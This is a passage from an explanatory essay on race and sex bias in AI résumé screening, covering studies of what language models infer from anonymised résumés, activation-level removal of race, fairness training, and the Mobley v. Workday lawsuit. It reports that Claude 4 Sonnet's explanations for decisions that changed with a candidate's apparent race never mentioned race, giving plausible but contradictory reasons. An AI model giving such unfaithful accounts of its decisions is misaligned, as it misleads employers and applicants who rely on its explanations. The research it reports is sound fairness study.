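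If courts accepted Starr's reading of the precedents, it would be hard to limit it to tools that disadvantage Black patients. A diabetes model that recommends screening for an Asian patient but not for a white patient with the same record also treats them differently because of a group statistic, as does Zink and colleagues' model. Starr thinks the legal test should be whether a practice deepens inequality, which would allow both models. But *Students for Fair Admissions*, decided in the same year, makes any explicit use of race harder to defend, and Title VI applies the same standard to private hospitals that take federal money. A hospital could argue that protecting patients' health is a compelling interest. An average gain of $1.50 per person would only weakly support that argument, so its best chance is where care is scarce and using race helps much more.

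The correction of transplant waiting times also uses race explicitly, because only Black candidates can receive it. In *Students for Fair Admissions*, the Supreme Court left room for race-based remedies that address specific past discrimination that broke the law. The correction fits that exception if Starr is right that the old equation was illegal, but it is harder to defend if the equation was a lawful medical judgement.

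## Hiring with language models

In most of the earlier cases, race or sex was a column in a table that a builder could delete. A résumé is free text, so removing the name and pronouns still leaves details such as the women's football team, the temple volunteering or the historically Black college, which can suggest the applicant's sex, religion or race. Many employers now screen résumés with language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of writing and can rate a résumé against a job advert without training on the employer's own records.

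An employer who wants a language model to ignore race or sex can edit the résumé, tell the model to disregard the trait, or alter the model's internal calculations. Researchers tested all three methods in 2025 and 2026, with mixed results.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

The problem is older than language models. Reuters reported in October 2018 that Amazon had begun building a program in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The program learned from résumés that the company had received over ten years, most of them from men. It marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges.

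Amazon's engineers made the program neutral to those terms, removing proxies one word at a time in models that recognised about 50,000 terms. They could not rule out that the program would sort men from women in other ways. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

### What a résumé reveals without a name

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, measured how much a language model can infer about a candidate's ethnicity and gender from an anonymous résumé. They generated 100 résumés for real job adverts in Singapore, then added languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women. A Malay candidate might volunteer at a mosque, and a female candidate might bake pastries. They made five versions of each résumé for each of the eight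 groups, 4,000 in total, without changing the qualifications.

The models inferred ethnicity and sex almost perfectly. Tan and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines how many members of a group a model finds with how often it is right when it names that group. A perfect score is 1. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored about 0.97 for ethnicity from languages alone. For sex, it scored 0.47 from languages alone, no better than chance, but 0.77 when school activities were added, 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies. Details that each reveal little can reveal a great deal when combined, as with the inputs to Amsterdam's welfare model.

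Human volunteers did about as well when they saw all the details, so anonymising these résumés would not have hidden much from a recruiter either. But Tan and colleagues chose the details to match stereotypes, and most real résumés probably reveal less.

An employer could delete the list of languages. Tan and colleagues did not test what the other details reveal about ethnicity without it, because they always removed languages last. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested this with 620 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney, all of which listed English as the only language. The résumés differed only in a passage about community work and interests, which suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background with cues that ranged from explicit to faint. Nine models that anyone can download identified the intended background 76% of the time on average. They were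 always right when the cues were explicit. With the faintest cues, the best model was right 69% of the time and the worst 9%.

Deleting the whole passage would hide these cues but also remove evidence of skills. Membership in a robotics club, for example, suggests that the applicant is male, but it is also evidence of technical interest.

Wording can also reveal sex when a language model has written the résumé. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) studied model-written résumés in German and found that a few words still helped to predict sex after anonymisation. In résumés written by Qwen models, these words included "Sport" and "ergebnisorientiert" (goal-oriented). Ethnicity was only weakly predictable. Men's and women's résumés did not differ consistently in their use of words from established lists of masculine and feminine language, so an employer who checked résumés against such lists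 could miss the words that help to predict sex.

### Whether the inference changes the rating

A model that can infer a trait does not necessarily use it. Tan and colleagues had 18 models rate the résumés in two ways. In one test, the models chose between each altered résumé and the original, which lacked the extra details, or called a tie. In the other, they scored every résumé from 1 to 100, and Tan and colleagues recorded which groups reached the top score for each job.

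Chinese men did best in both tests. Indian candidates did worst in the comparisons and Malay women did worst in the scoring. The gap between the best-treated and worst-treated groups averaged 6.5 percentage points in the comparisons and 6.3 points in the scoring, measured by the share of jobs where a group reached the top score. Asking the models to explain their answers first raised both averages to 7.2 points, though some models became fairer.

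The models were affected even more by the presence of irrelevant details than by the group those details suggested. A fair model would have an average win rate of 50% in the comparisons, but these models were off by about 10 percentage points on average. In the scoring test, every version of a résumé should have tied for first place, yet the average group received the top score for only about 30% of jobs. The ethnic gap is therefore part of a wider sensitivity to irrelevant details, and an employer who fixed only the gap would still have a model that ranks people partly by their hobbies.

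Chen and Xiao found that language models gave minority and Anglo versions of the same résumé almost the same rating, with differences of less than 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. They also found that a badly designed test can create the appearance of discrimination. When they made the models choose between two résumés, the models overwhelmingly picked the first, and the ratio of selection rates between groups was 0.39, far below the four-fifths threshold. When they allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie at least 94% of the time, and the apparent discrimination disappeared.

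Tan and colleagues allowed their models to declare ties and presented each pair in both orders, so forced choices cannot explain their results. The disagreement more likely comes from the strength of the candidates. Chen and Xiao's candidates met every mandatory requirement, and most of the models shortlisted all of them. Tan and colleagues gave their candidates small weaknesses, so an irrelevant detail could more easily affect the result. Neither team tested this explanation, and the two studies also used different countries, groups and models. Chen and Xiao acknowledge that their tests could have missed small effects.

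### Instructions that stopped working

Instead of editing the résumé, an employer can tell the model not to discriminate. This worked well in earlier experiments, but Karvonen and Marks suspected that those experiments were too simple (*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, 2025).

One experiment used 111 real résumés from information technology workers, changing only the names and pronouns so that each appeared to come from a Black or white man or woman. The model decided whether to interview the candidate. Its instructions always included one of four warnings against bias, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a long statement of principles. In the simple setting, four downloadable models selected Black and white candidates for interviews at nearly equal rates.

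Karvonen and Marks then kept the warnings against bias but added details a real employer would supply, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, the gap for the model Mistral Small grew from 2 to 11 percentage points. Gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared in three leading commercial models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

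All of these gaps favoured Black candidates over white ones, and the smaller gaps by sex favoured women. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's remarks about diversity caused the gaps, but the gaps remained about as large when they deleted those remarks. Descriptions of General Motors and the software company Palantir produced gaps in the same direction.

The realistic setting also made the models stricter, which explains part of the change. Mistral Small accepted 87% of candidates in the simple setting and 40% in the realistic one. In a logistic regression, the same small change in a candidate's score moves the acceptance rate about twice as much at 40% as at 87%. That would widen a 2-point gap to about 4 points, so most of the increase to 11 must have another cause.

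Asking the commercial models for a short explanation before each decision removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the models were instructed to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The explanations also did not help detect bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed depending on the candidate's apparent race or sex, and none of the explanations mentioned either. In one case, the model gave plausible reasons that an employer could cite for opposite decisions on the same résumé. It accepted a Black woman because her skills from government work were transferable, and rejected a white man partly because his experience was in government.

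The effect persisted in another test, in which Karvonen and Marks replaced names with membership of a college's alumni network. The models favoured candidates linked to Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory, mostly white universities in the same two cities.

These gaps are the reverse of those in Singapore, where minority candidates did worse. An employer therefore cannot assume that a model will favour or harm a particular group, or that test results for one job description will hold for another.

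### Removing race and sex inside the model

Karvonen and Marks instead changed the model's internal calculations. A language model converts each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called an activation, and updates it through a series of layers. An activation can be treated as a point in space, and it often moves in a consistent direction when a particular idea is present. Karvonen and Marks looked for the directions that correspond to race and sex.

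To find the direction for race, they gave the model artificial descriptions of people that signalled whether each person was Black or white. At each layer they averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other. After some rescaling, this difference gives a direction u of length 1. They then measured how far each group's average lies along u and took the midpoint of the two values, b.

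When the model reads a real résumé, the method changes every activation v to

v′ = v − (v·u − b)·u

The term v·u measures how far the activation lies along the race direction. Suppose the average is 3 for Black candidates and 1 for white ones, so that b is 2. The method then moves every activation to 2 along this direction and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. If a word in a résumé produces an activation at 2.7, the method moves it back by 0.7. Karvonen and Marks did the same for sex.

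This method closely resembles estimate-then-average, because both give everyone the same middle value for race. The builder needs examples labelled by race to model it and then remove it, but never has to ask real applicants their race. Unlike estimate-then-average, which replaces a known input, this method replaces the model's own inference about race, including anything inferred from a college or a club.

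The method reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most tests and less than 2.5 points in all of them. It also worked in the college test, even though the directions came from separate, artificial texts. That is good evidence that the models had been reacting to race and not just to the colleges' reputations.

The table gives the cost on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and the share of candidates accepted in the realistic setting.

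| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Three of the models lost little general ability, and the smallest lost nearly 4 points. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to correcting bias, but that cannot fully explain the change in the last row. The gaps for race and sex were both 11 points, so raising everyone to the level of the best-treated group would have increased average acceptance by only about 11 points, not the 13.5 observed. The method evidently made this model more lenient in general, so an employer would have to reset its standard afterwards.

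Mistral Small instead became stricter. It had favoured Black and female candidates, so they probably lost the most from the change, much as women did when Reid and O'Callaghan removed gender from their simulated hiring data.

Karvonen and Marks tested only two races and two sexes, and did not use detailed job descriptions. Their method also requires access to a model's internals. An employer who rents a commercial model usually lacks this access and would have to rely on the company that built it.

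### Networks trained for equal selection rates

Forcing a network to select groups at equal rates can have the opposite effect on its internal calculations. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) trained networks to recognise traits such as smiling in photographs of celebrities. They penalised any difference between groups in how often the network predicted a trait, with a weight λ like the one lenders use in searching for less discriminatory models. Once trained, the network received only the photograph.

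Lohaus and colleagues then tested how easily a simple model could tell a person's group from the network's last layer. In 71 of 72 combinations of task and protected attribute, a larger λ tended to make this easier. For example, when the task was to predict whether people had rated someone as attractive, accuracy in identifying the person's sex rose from about 90% to 98%. The result was similar when they changed the training labels instead of adding a penalty.

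Like the best blind predictors that Generali Lince and colleagues described, the network had to infer group membership to even out the results. Lohaus and colleagues demonstrated this by building a network that did so openly:

F(x) = f(x) + a₁·g(x) + a₂

Here f scores the photograph for the task, g estimates the person's sex, and a₁ sets how many points that estimate adds or subtracts. Both f and g are weighted sums of the same internal numbers, so Lohaus and colleagues could merge them into a single set of weights. The merged network has the same structure as an ordinary one, so inspecting that structure would not reveal a bonus for sex.

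On some tasks, this network made nearly the same decisions as the networks trained with a penalty. Lohaus and colleagues could also identify people who would have received a "yes" if they had appeared to be of the other sex. They conclude that the usual training methods amount to disparate treatment. Lipton and colleagues had warned of this in theory and shown it with simulated hair lengths, and Lohaus and colleagues found it in real networks.

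A photograph of a face reveals sex far more reliably than most résumés do, so the effect may be weaker in hiring. The effect also depends on the goal. Karvonen and Marks wanted models to treat identical résumés identically, which a model can do by ignoring race. To select groups with different résumés at equal rates, a model has to distinguish between the groups, whether or not anyone gives it the attribute.

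### When blindness does harm

Two studies from 2025 raise a different concern, that training a language model to avoid race or sex can make the model worse. In *Aligned but Blind*, Lihao Sun, Chengzhi Mao and colleagues compared models before and after alignment, the additional training meant to make a model helpful and safe. The aligned models seemed unbiased when asked directly about race. But in word-association tests, they linked "black" with negative words and "white" with positive ones more often than the unaligned models did.

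"Black" and "white" can refer to races or to colours. Sun and colleagues looked inside the models and found that, when the context was ambiguous, aligned models were less likely than unaligned ones to represent the words as races in their early layers. They suggest that training against prejudice takes effect only when the model represents race as a topic, so the stereotype can remain when it does not. Strengthening the representation of race in the early layers reduced the bias.

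This seems to conflict with Karvonen and Marks, who reduced bias by neutralising race. But Sun and colleagues studied associations between words, while Karvonen and Marks measured interview decisions, which are closer to what an employer needs to know. For hiring, the main lesson of *Aligned but Blind* is that an employer should not assume race has no effect just because a model doesn't mention it. Claude 4 Sonnet's explanations also fit this lesson.

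Angelina Wang, Michelle Phan and colleagues argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that a model should sometimes treat groups differently. For example, the US military draft applies only to men, so a model that gives the same answer about it for men and women is wrong. They wrote 16,000 questions, some like this and others where groups should be treated alike, and tested ten models on them. A model could do well on ordinary tests of bias and still fail to distinguish groups when it should, and common methods for reducing bias could make this worse.

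A model that rates résumés should mostly treat groups alike, but disability is a partial exception. A gap in someone's employment history may be due to illness. A recruiter who knows the reason can disregard the gap, but a model that ignores disability will mark the candidate down for it.

Companies have since replaced most of the models in both studies. The résumé experiments of 2026 used newer models but did not repeat these tests, so it is uncertain whether the results still hold.

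### The ban on adjusting test scores

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Its 1991 ban on group cut-offs also stops employers from altering test results in other ways on any of these grounds. Lohaus and colleagues point out that the ban applies even when the purpose is affirmative action.

If a résumé rating counts as such a test, an employer cannot lawfully correct an 11-point gap in favour of Black candidates by lowering their scores, or the opposite gap by raising them. The employer could instead choose a different model, rewrite the instructions or remove irrelevant text before anyone applies. Under *Ricci*, employers have the most freedom to make changes at that stage.

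Karvonen and Marks's method is harder to classify. It applies one formula to every résumé to make the candidate's apparent race irrelevant, as disparate treatment law demands. But the size of the adjustment depends on how strongly the résumé suggests a particular race, so a candidate who loses an interview could argue that the employer altered the result on the basis of race. The argument that the method complies with the law seems stronger, because it removes a difference in treatment between otherwise identical candidates. It would be much harder to defend a network that had learned to add points for one group, as Lohaus and colleagues' networks did.

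### *Mobley v. Workday*

The leading American case on automated hiring is against Workday, whose software employers use to receive and sort job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. According to Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system without success, and some rejections came within hours. His résumé lists Morehouse College, which the plaintiffs argue could have indicated his race. Karvonen and Marks found that a link to Morehouse helped candidates, but they did not test Workday's software, and an effect in one model is poor evidence of the same effect in another.

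Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but allowed the claim of disparate impact. In its defence, Workday said in a statement quoted by Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits like race, age, or disability." That answers a claim of disparate treatment well but does not answer one of disparate impact, though Workday also says it tests its products for harm to protected groups.

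In May 2025, Lin gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls the standard for this step low, and the ruling did not decide whether Workday had discriminated. More than 15,000 people have joined. In June 2026, Lin also allowed claims under California law and a claim that the software rejects people because of "proxy indicators" of disability, such as gaps in employment. If that claim succeeds, removing protected attributes from a hiring model will not be enough to satisfy disability law.

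The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to represent applicants nationwide in claims about race, sex, age and disability. Workday filed its opposition on 10 November and asked Lin to split up the age group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that employers make the decisions and configure the tools, and that there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of those who joined. Workday also says applicants report the same outcomes from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

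Workday adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday handed over contain no ages. The plaintiffs could try to estimate ages from graduation dates or years of experience, but those estimates would have errors like those in lenders' estimates of race. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

The federal retreat from disparate impact does not end the case, because private plaintiffs brought it. Title VII has also included disparate impact in its text since 1991, so an agency cannot remove it by changing a regulation, which is how the CFPB removed it for credit. Disparate impact claims over age are less certain, because courts disagree about whether job applicants, and not just employees, can bring them under the separate age discrimination law. AARP, an organisation for older people, has supported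 the plaintiffs on disparate impact, according to the title of Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*.

### State and city rules

Some states have rules for automated hiring. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 forbids employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. The zip code rule removes only one proxy, and a model that reads free text can infer much the same information from a school or a local sports club. The ban on discriminatory effects therefore matters more for language models.

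According to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, a Connecticut law in force since 1 October 2026 prevents employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to commission an independent audit of an automated hiring tool every year and publish selection rates by sex and race. Employers therefore need data on applicants' sex and race, even if the tool does not use it. The law sets no minimum ratio between groups, and it does not cover age or disability, which are central to Mobley's case. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but Mills notes that a state audit in December 2025 found the city's enforcement weak.

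A tool can also pass an audit and still discriminate. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports that a Stanford study found this pattern by race and role. Averaging across jobs can hide the discrimination. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each of two jobs. For an engineering job, the tool selects 30% of the Black applicants and 60% of the white ones, and for a sales job it does the reverse. Each group has an overall selection rate of 45%, so an audit that combines the jobs shows no disparity, even though the ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher is 0.5 within each job.
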